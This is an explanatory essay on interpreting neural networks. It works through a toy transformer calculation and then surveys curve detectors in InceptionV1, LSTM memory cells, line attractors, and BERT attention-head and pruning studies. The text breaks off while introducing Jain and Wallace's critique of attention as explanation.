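# Interpreting transformers: from image and recurrent networks to the mathematical framework for transformer circuits

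## What a transformer computes and what it means to explain it

Interpretability is the area of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers design the training process that sets these numbers, but they do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those mechanisms. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code.

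Researchers developed many interpretability methods on networks that classify images and on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time. Transformers have since replaced both in language work, and their internal structure is different enough to need its own methods. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Language models such as GPT-3 keep only the decoder. A decoder-only model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

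### One sentence through the model

Real models are too large to follow by hand, so we use an invented one with a vocabulary of four tokens ("the", "cat", "sat", "down") and give it the input "the cat sat".

The embedding matrix, W_E, has one column for each token in the vocabulary. In the invented model, "the" is (1, 1), "cat" is (0, 2), "sat" is (2, 0) and "down" is (1, 0). Looking up the three input tokens gives one vector per position. These vectors start the residual stream, a running sum at each position that every later layer reads from and adds to. The number of entries in each vector is d_model, which is 2 here and was 512 in the original transformer.

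An attention layer comes next, and only attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of attention heads, and each head multiplies every residual-stream vector x by three matrices to get a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

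Suppose that W_K, W_V and W_O leave a vector unchanged and that W_Q swaps its two coordinates, so the query at "sat" is (0, 2). The head takes the dot product of this query with each key and divides it by √2, the square root of the number of coordinates in a key. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push softmax into a range where its gradients are close to zero.

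| Position | Key | Dot product with (0, 2) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.187 |
| cat | (0, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.768 |
| sat | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |

The values equal the keys in this example, so the weighted sum is 0.187 × (1, 1) + 0.768 × (0, 2) + 0.045 × (2, 0) = (0.277, 1.723). Most of this sum comes from "cat". The output matrix W_O would normally transform the sum, but here it leaves the sum unchanged. Adding the sum to the stream at "sat" gives (2.277, 1.723).

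The head does the same calculation at every position, but each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the model could use the token it has to predict. A mask enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The full table of weights is the attention pattern, A. Its row for "the" is (1, 0, 0), its row for "cat" is (0.804, 0.196, 0), and its row for "sat" is the last column of the table above.

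An MLP layer follows attention and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. Each number the nonlinear function produces is the activity of one neuron. The original transformer used the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and had 2,048 neurons per layer. The invented model has one neuron, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (0, 2). At "sat" its activity is 2.277 − 1.723 = 0.554, so it adds (0, 1.108) to the stream, which becomes (2.277, 2.831).

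A large model repeats this pair of layers many times; GPT-3 has 96 such blocks. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. If W_U has rows (0.5, 0) for "the", (0, 0) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "sat" and (0, 1) for "down", the logits are 1.14, 0, −2.28 and 2.83. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.80.

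The loss measures how good the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. If the text continues with "down", the loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22 nats; if it continues with "the", the loss is 1.92 nats. Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce the average loss over a large body of text.

The shapes below list rows first and follow *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose algebra the later sections work through.

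| Symbol | Shape | Role | Shape in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × n_vocab | embeds tokens | 2 × 4 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | make queries, keys and values | 2 × 2 |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | writes a head's result to the stream | 2 × 2 |
| A | n_context × n_context | attention pattern | 3 × 3 |
| W_I (MLP input) | d_mlp × d_model | feeds the neurons | 1 × 2 |
| W_O (MLP output) | d_model × d_mlp | writes the neurons' output to the stream | 2 × 1 |
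| W_U | n_vocab × d_model | turns the stream into logits | 4 × 2 |

Here n_vocab is the size of the vocabulary, n_context the number of positions, d_head the length of a head's queries, keys and values, and d_mlp the number of neurons. In real models d_head is much smaller than d_model. In the small models in the 2021 paper, d_head is typically 64 and d_model 768. Elhage and colleagues omit the division by √d_head from their formulas, which is harmless because W_Q can absorb it. Some other works, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), write vectors as rows, so every shape in them is the transpose of the one given here.

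The example also leaves out several parts of a transformer. Attention scores alone carry no information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues supplied it by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors in the stream. Current models apply it just before each layer reads them. An attention layer also has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. A later section rewrites their combined output as a sum.

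Each layer of a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, applies the same fixed weights to a small neighbourhood around every position. An attention head instead computes from its input which positions to combine. A single attention layer can link any two positions that the mask allows, whereas a convolutional network usually needs several layers to link distant positions.

A recurrent network stores information about earlier inputs in a hidden state, which it computes at each step from the previous hidden state and the current input. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, and information from an early token can reach a later one without passing through every position in between.

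### Features, circuits and the choice of axes

Interpretability researchers look for features and circuits inside a transformer, and these are defined more loosely than the transformer itself. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Python code". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) identified features with directions, meaning particular combinations of the neurons in a layer. It defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

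"Feature" is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model relies on but no chemist has yet described. They settled on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular and advised against getting attached to any definition too early.

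If features are directions, it matters whether the coordinate axes are likely to be among them. In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture gives the axes a special meaning. Suppose the stream contains the vector (1, −1) and a later layer reads it with weights (1, 0), obtaining 1. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns the vector into (1.41, 0) and the weights into (0.71, 0.71), so the layer computes 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 0, which is still 1. If every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated in the same way, the model's coordinates change but its outputs don't.

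Applying a ReLU directly to the same vector, (1, −1), gives (1, 0). Rotating the vector first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so changing the axes changes the function. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. MLP neurons, tokens and attention patterns have a privileged basis, while the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not.

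A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron means, but it does not guarantee that the neuron has a single meaning. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

Trained models also depart from the theory that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. Coordinates along random directions should not do this. Yet when they rotated all the matrices of a closely related model, the loss barely moved from its baseline of about 3.02 nats (a geometric mean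 probability of roughly 5% on the right token), so the computation does not need the outliers. They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, a common training algorithm, because it scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The architecture therefore does not require a privileged basis, but a particular trained model may still have unusual axes.

### Correlation, cause and algorithm

The single neuron in the invented model is enough to separate three kinds of explanation that are easy to run together.

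Its activity at the three positions of "the cat sat" is 0, 0 and 0.554. A researcher who only recorded activity would call it a "sat" detector, or perhaps a verb detector. Such explanations describe what internal activity correlates with. Researchers often find these correlations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour from a layer's activity. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal inference in interpretability, uses a chatbot's refusals as its example. If activity at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that influences both the layer's activity and the refusal.

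Showing that a component causes an output requires intervening on the component. The usual intervention is ablation, which means replacing the component's contribution with zero or some other value, letting the rest of the computation continue, and comparing the new output with the original. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability of "down" from 0.80 to 0.57, so the neuron does promote "down" in this sentence.

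Ablating the attention head instead raises the probability of "down" from 0.80 to 0.93, although the head's own output adds 1.72 to the logit for "down". This happens because the head also reduces the neuron's activity. Without the head, that activity would be 2 rather than 0.554, and each unit adds 2 to the same logit, so the head indirectly lowers the logit by 2.89. Whether the head "promotes" the token therefore depends on whether we mean its direct contribution or its total effect. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state such a target quantity, the estimand, before they interpret a result. They also say that a successful intervention shows that changing the activity changes refusals under the conditions tested, but does not show that the activity is *the* refusal mechanism or guarantee the same effect on new kinds of prompt.

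Published work often skips this step. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found none with a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers commonly reported ablation effects and similar scores instead. The ten papers were hand-picked, but a second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, found the same general pattern. Some of the second audit's exact counts depended on the coding rules.

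The remaining option is to read the algorithm from the weights. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by W_E shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary drives it directly: 0 for "the", −2 for "cat", 2 for "sat" and 1 for "down". The label "sat detector" was wrong, or at least incomplete, because "down" also drives the neuron, which "the cat sat" alone could not have revealed. The same numbers explain the odd ablation result, since the head copies mainly from "cat", which inhibits the neuron. An explanation based on the weights also covers inputs that nobody has tried. That matters if understanding a network includes being able to predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, as it does in the definition that Sharkey and colleagues adopt.

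This kind of explanation is also the most difficult to obtain. The invented model has one neuron and an embedding that can be described in a sentence, whereas a real one has thousands of neurons per layer, many of them polysemantic, with nonlinear functions between them. A popular workaround is to train a simpler substitute that reproduces a layer's activity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that such a substitute has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to say what the network's actual weights are doing or how the model will behave on other kinds of text.

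Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training favours pieces that let the model rely on only a few for any given input. Removing the others in any combination must leave the output nearly unchanged, even when an adversarial search picks the combination to do the most damage. Ablation therefore helps to define the parts before anyone tries to explain what they do. The researchers used these parts to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses gendered possessive pronouns, and to edit by hand the weights involved in its predictions about emotion.

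## Before transformers: curve detectors in InceptionV1 and memory cells in LSTMs

Some of the most detailed early attempts to read an algorithm from a network's weights involved image networks. Between March 2020 and April 2021, the online journal *Distill* published the Circuits thread, a series of articles about InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. In the first article, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worth thousands of hours of study.

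Because a convolutional network reuses the same weights across the image, a single neuron produces a whole grid of activity.

### Identifying a curve detector

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges at its own preferred orientation. InceptionV1's training rewarded only correct image categories and did not directly reward detecting curves. Much of the testing focused on one neuron, 3b:379.

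One test, feature visualisation, repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the neuron's activity. The results were always curves, even with an added term that rewarded variety. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity, so the test gives evidence that curves cause the neuron to activate. But these images are extreme, and the neuron could behave differently on ordinary ones.

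The researchers therefore turned to ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train the network, where 3b:379 fired in 11% of cases. It responded most strongly to well-formed curves at the right orientation, and weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Many of the top images showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether the neuron was a clock detector. Because its activity before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activity in the preceding layer, they could multiply each activity by its weight to see what each part of the image contributed. They found that the contributions came from the curves.

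Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activity. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. But strong firing is so rare that the neuron fires weakly or not at all for most of the images he would call curves. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and did not report a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's false alarms and misses. Instead, they weighted each level of activity by its contribution to the neuron's average output, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. This is plausible, since a closer look at many of the images revealed faint curves, but 45% is a lot to attribute to error.

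Artificial drawings gave cleaner results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple curves raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or brightness had little effect, but barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Rotating a photograph of a curve made one neuron in the family stop firing as the next started. The ten neurons did not cover every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, filled most of the gaps with features from a sparse autoencoder. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that all these detectors read from one continuous representation of orientation.

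Together, the tests are strong evidence that curves cause 3b:379 to fire, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Olah and colleagues accepted this limit and said that any other cause must be rare or weak.

### Reading weights as small images

This doesn't explain how the network computes a curve, so the researchers turned to the weights. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid, which can be viewed as a small image.

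The following grid gives invented weights from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one. Each entry shows how much the early detector's activity at that offset adds to the later detector.

| Vertical offset | 2 left | 1 left | Centre | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 up | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Centre | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
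| 1 down | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 down | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The positive weights form an arch. If the early detector has activity 1 at the five points of the arch and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 5. If it has activity 1 along the whole row above the centre instead, the sum is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. After adding a bias of −3 and applying the ReLU, the results are 2 and 0, so the later neuron fires for the arch and not for the row.

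The real 5 × 5 grids look much like this. When the early and late detectors had similar orientations, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights along the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When the orientations were opposed, the weights along the curve were negative. The pattern also rotated with the preferred orientation of the later neuron, as expected if the whole family uses one algorithm.

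A grid is informative only if the researcher already knows what the input neuron responds to, so Voss and colleagues labelled the neurons with feature visualisations.

Many interesting connections span more than one layer. For these, the researchers multiplied the intervening weight matrices together and called the result expanded weights. They did this even for the curve grids, because InceptionV1 compresses many neurons into a narrow layer before applying the 5 × 5 weights. The product ignores the ReLU in between, which causes problems in some cases but not others.

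Boundary detectors show how the method can fail. These neurons respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. In a simplified version, let h be the activity of a fine-texture neuron and l that of a coarse-texture neuron on the same side of the boundary. One intermediate neuron computes ReLU(h − l), another computes ReLU(l − h), and the boundary detector adds the two. The expanded weight from h to the boundary detector is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, even though h affects the output. If l is 0, raising h from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. If l is 2, the same change lowers the output from 2 to 1. These opposite effects cancel in the expanded weight because it leaves out the context that determines which one occurs.

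### Building the circuit by hand

A good explanation of an algorithm should let someone rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) summarises that account as a progression from Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles, through lines and early curves to full curve detectors. The researchers then showed both networks the same artificial curves, and the hand-built neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

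This is a demanding test because a vague or badly wrong account would not have produced working weights. The result shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient for the behaviour on those drawings, but not that the trained network uses nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original network, and these could matter more on cluttered photographs than on clean arcs.

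The approach also worked on some higher-level neurons. A car detector had positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its grid and from wheel detectors in the lower part. In the next layer, however, the network spread its car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs, an early sign of the problems polysemantic neurons would cause.

### Memory cells in recurrent networks

Research on text had meanwhile concentrated on recurrent networks, especially the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM keeps a memory vector c and, at each step, updates it and produces an output h:

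c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates f, i and o hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and its previous output. They control how much each memory cell keeps, takes in and outputs, respectively. The vector g holds candidate new values between −1 and 1. Because the gates act on each coordinate separately, the cells form a privileged basis.

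A memory cell can track quotation marks with only a few gate settings. At an opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1 set the cell to 1. At every ordinary character, f = 1 and i = 0 leave it unchanged. At the closing mark, f = 0 and i = 0 clear it. It was unclear whether training on real text would produce such a solution.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character by a cell's value. One cell was active inside quotations. Another started each line at a high value and decreased with every character until the line ended. In the network trained on code, other cells tracked comments or indentation depth.

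The quote cell kept its value across a passage of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100. The researchers suggested that the cell learned on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. Holding a value that long requires a forget gate very close to 1. With no new input, a cell that starts at 1 keeps 0.79 of its value after 230 steps if the gate is 0.999, but only 0.10 if the gate is 0.99.

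Karpathy and colleagues also compared their networks with models that predict from counts of short character sequences. On *War and Peace*, their best recurrent network reached a test loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for a model that uses the previous 20 characters. LSTMs did particularly well on special characters that depend on distant context, which supports the view that the networks use long-range information. But neither the coloured text nor the comparison shows that the quote cell itself affects the predictions.

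It is also hard to know what a cell should store when the input is real text. *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for inspecting LSTM states, included a check on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where the correct nesting depth is known at every position. The trained LSTM's states changed mainly at parentheses, as they should if they record depth.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) intervened on a single unit of a recurrent network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). They then trained a simple classifier to decide from the network's final state whether a review was positive or negative, with a penalty that favours reliance on few units. The classifier relied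 heavily on one unit.

A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from the website IMDB. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The best system at the time, which used labelled reviews in training, scored 94.09%.

Radford and colleagues inferred that the single unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains. The figures do not quite establish this, because adding other units to the classifier would also improve it little if they carried copies of the same information. A stronger test would be to remove the sentiment unit and measure how well the other 4,095 predict sentiment.

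The researchers also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At +1 the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at −1 mostly unfavourable ones, although some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. This showed that the unit influences what the network writes, but nobody had traced the weights that feed the unit, so how the network computes sentiment from a sequence of bytes remained unknown.

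### The whole state as a moving point

Another line of work studied the entire hidden state instead of individual units. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) treated the hidden state as a point that moves through space as the network reads. A recurrent network applies the same function at every step, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the current input, so researchers can look for fixed points, states that F leaves unchanged when the input carries no information. Near a fixed point, a matrix of derivatives approximates F. The matrix's eigenvalues give the factors by which small displacements in different directions grow or shrink at each step.

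In a simple example, the state has two coordinates. At each step F keeps the first coordinate, halves the second, and then adds (1, 1) for "good", (−1, 1) for "bad" and nothing for any other word. Starting from (0, 0), the words "good good bad" take the state to (1, 1), then (2, 1.5), then (1, 1.75). After four neutral words the state is (1, 0.11). The second coordinate is now close to zero, while the first still equals the number of good words minus the number of bad ones. Neutral words don't change a state whose second coordinate is zero, so these fixed points form a line. The line is called a line attractor because the eigenvalue is 1 along it and 0.5 across it.

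Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in networks trained to classify reviews. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the line. The same structure appeared in LSTMs, simpler gated networks and plain recurrent networks, on several datasets. This finding comes closer to an algorithm than the sentiment unit does, because it describes how evidence accumulates over a whole review. The line can also point in any direction, so it doesn't have to match the axis of a single unit. Radford's unit may be a case where such a line lies almost along one axis, but this is a guess, because the two studies trained different networks for different tasks.

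### What transferred to transformers

The methods described so far relied on neurons with a privileged basis, weights organised by spatial offset, and a single state that the network updates in sequence. A transformer has such neurons, but only in its MLP layers. Researchers can collect the texts that most activate one of these neurons, write artificial examples, or fix its activation and observe the output, much as they did for 3b:379 and the sentiment unit. Feature visualisation is harder to apply because it makes tiny changes to pixels, and a token can't be changed slightly.

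Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, and their queries, keys and values lack a privileged basis. Even in the MLP layers, polysemantic neurons remain an obstacle to interpretation, a problem that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) addresses.

Some features reappear in transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that an image transformer builds line detectors from colour contrasts, curve detectors from lines, and more complex curve detectors from both. This sequence is close to the one in InceptionV1, although the analysis used a simplified replacement for the transformer.

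Spatial offset is a harder loss. For a sequence, a convolution computes

y_t = Σ_δ W_δ x_{t−δ}

with a separate matrix W_δ for each offset δ. An attention head computes

y_t = Σ_s A_{t,s} W_O W_V x_s

where A_{t,s} is the weight that position t gives to position s. The matrices W_O and W_V are the same for every offset, and the attention pattern A depends on the input. The head therefore has no fixed grid of weights to display.

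One exception is an attention head that always attends to a fixed offset δ, which is a convolution whose kernel has one nonzero position. For every input, A_{t,s} is 1 when s = t − δ and 0 otherwise, so y_t = W_O W_V x_{t−δ}. This is one term of the convolution, with W_δ = W_O W_V. Several such heads with different offsets add up to a convolution with a larger kernel. Nine of them can reproduce a 3 × 3 kernel on an image.

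Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved this for image models whose attention scores can depend on relative position. Their construction gives each pair of positions the score −α‖δ − Δ‖², where δ is the offset between them, Δ is the offset assigned to the head, and α is a positive constant. In one dimension with α = 10, the position at offset Δ receives a weight of about 0.9999. Softmax keeps this weight below 1, but increasing α brings it arbitrarily close.

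Two conditions limit the match. The product W_O W_V has rank at most d_head, so one head can't reproduce a matrix W_δ of higher rank. Attention weights must also sum to 1, so when the intended position is past the edge of the input, the head still has to attend to some other position, whereas a convolution usually reads zeros.

A single attention pattern also can't show that a head works this way. In the invented model that read "the cat sat", the head selects tokens by content, but its pattern looks like a convolution with an offset of one because it gives most of its weight to the previous token, both at "cat" (0.804) and at "sat" (0.768). If the input is "cat the sat", the head at "sat" still gives 0.768 to "cat", which is now two positions back. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires varying the input or examining how the model's weights produce the attention scores. The same ambiguity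 affects attempts to explain a model from its attention maps alone.

An LSTM with 4,096 memory cells updates the same 4,096 numbers at each step, however much text it has read. A transformer has no single updated state like this. It keeps keys and values for every earlier position, so the amount of information available grows with the text. After 1,000 tokens, one head with d_head = 64 has 128,000 of these numbers available, and each layer has many heads.

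An LSTM needs a quote cell to track whether it is inside a quotation, but a transformer can leave that information at the opening mark, and an attention head can retrieve it when needed. Researchers should therefore look for memory in a different place. Some MLP neuron might still be active throughout quotations, but the architecture does not require one. Fixed-point analysis also has no direct equivalent in transformers, because successive layers usually have different weights, so there is no single function F to apply repeatedly.

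Of the earlier methods, multiplying weight matrices transferred best to transformers. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the 2021 framework appeared, that their study of transformers builds heavily on the *Distill* work. In InceptionV1, expanded weights were an approximation because the product skipped over ReLUs. A transformer without MLP layers has no ReLUs, so if layer normalisation is set aside and the attention patterns are held fixed, every path from an input token to the logits is exactly a product of matrices.

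## BERT: what attention maps show and whether they explain predictions

Early research on how transformers work focused on attention patterns because they seemed readable without further analysis. Researchers usually drew the pattern for a sentence as a grid, called an attention map.

Much of this work used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder with no mask, so each position can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Google trained it on 3.3 billion tokens of English to fill in hidden words and to judge whether the second half of an input followed the first in the original text. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each sentence. BERT also adds a start marker to each input and a separator after each stretch of text, and these special tokens turned out to be very important.

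### Heads that follow grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the base model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads attended by position alone, with four putting more than half of their attention on the previous token and five on the next. More surprisingly, the separator tokens received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. A full-length passage contains two of them, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 2/128 of it, or less than 2%.

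Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to separators when the pattern it detects is absent, because its weights must still sum to 1. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for words other than nouns it attends mostly to the separator. They also computed how sensitive BERT's loss was to each attention weight and found that, from layer 5 on, changing the attention to separators made almost no difference. If separators instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use, heads should attend broadly when they compute a separator's own vector, but they put more than 90% of that attention on the separators themselves.

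They then tested the heads on newspaper sentences in which linguists had linked each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat sat", "the" depends on "cat" and "cat" depends on "sat". For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, with no further training. They compared these predictions with those of the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right.

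| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed position (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads after the fact slightly inflates their scores. That could easily explain a lead of 0.2 points, but hardly one of 47. So some heads closely follow particular grammatical relations, although nobody trained BERT on grammar and no single head follows grammar in general. Another head did fairly well at linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. It chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two mentions and 69% for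 a system of hand-written rules.

To measure how much grammar BERT's 144 attention maps contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe to predict from them which word each word depends on. It was right for 61% of words. A second probe, which also received standard word vectors from another source, was right for 77%, but only 30% when the maps came from a BERT with mostly random weights. A small network given only the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, so BERT's maps add about 19 points. Other researchers, including Tenney and colleagues, trained probes on the internal vectors of BERT-like models instead of their attention. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, reviews the research on BERT. All of these probes can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, which is the same limit described earlier for refusals.

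### Removing heads

Pruning experiments test more directly whether a model uses its attention heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019) studied translation models with the original encoder-decoder design, whose encoder has 48 heads. They sorted the important encoder heads into three kinds. Positional heads gave their largest weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads were at least 10% more accurate than a fixed-position rule at identifying some grammatical relation. The third kind was a single first-layer head in every model that pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

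To find out whether the other heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1 and continued training with a modified loss:

L = L_translation + λ Σ (1 − P(g_i = 0))

The sum is the expected number of heads still switched on, so a larger λ removes more of them. The gates are random during training, so gradient methods can reduce this number. In practice, each gate ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed. The decoder's weights stayed fixed so that the decoder could not compensate for the removed encoder heads.

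On English-to-Russian news translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15, from about 29.6. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations.) On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with identifiable roles tended to be removed last, and with 17 heads left, the encoder still had every role the researchers had found. This is good evidence that the roles matter for translation, but weaker evidence that the 38 removed heads had contributed nothing, because the encoder kept training while they were being removed and could adapt. Some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammar as well.

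Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Their English-to-French model had 96 encoder heads and scored 36.05 BLEU. Removing one encoder head at a time changed the score significantly for only eight heads, and four of those removals raised it. They also reduced individual layers to their single best head. One head was enough for most layers, including every layer of a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. A few layers of the translation model needed more. Keeping only one head in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, the largest drop, compared with 1.55 for the layer before it.

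Removing heads one at a time can understate how much a model depends on them. If two heads write the same information to the residual stream, removing either one does nothing, but removing both may do a lot of damage. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked all the heads by how sensitive the loss was to turning each one down, and removed them cumulatively. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably, and beyond that it dropped sharply. Most heads in these models are individually dispensable, but removing most of them together does serious damage unless the model can retrain.

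A comparison with Voita and colleagues suggests that retraining matters a lot. When Michel and colleagues pruned only the encoder's self-attention to 20% of its heads, without retraining, the model still translated, but its score fell by about 6 points to around 30 BLEU. Voita and colleagues, who did retrain, kept a similar share of the heads in a smaller encoder and lost 0.15 points. The models differ in other ways too, so not all of that gap is due to retraining.

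### The dispute over explanation

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned. They said that finding a head that tracks grammar is important even if the model doesn't always use that head for a given task. Other researchers asked the harder question of whether attention weights explain why a model made a particular prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that they largely do not.

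Their main experiments did not use transformers. An LSTM read each text in both directions and produced a hidden state h_t for every word. One attention layer gave each state a weight α_t, and the classifier saw only the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

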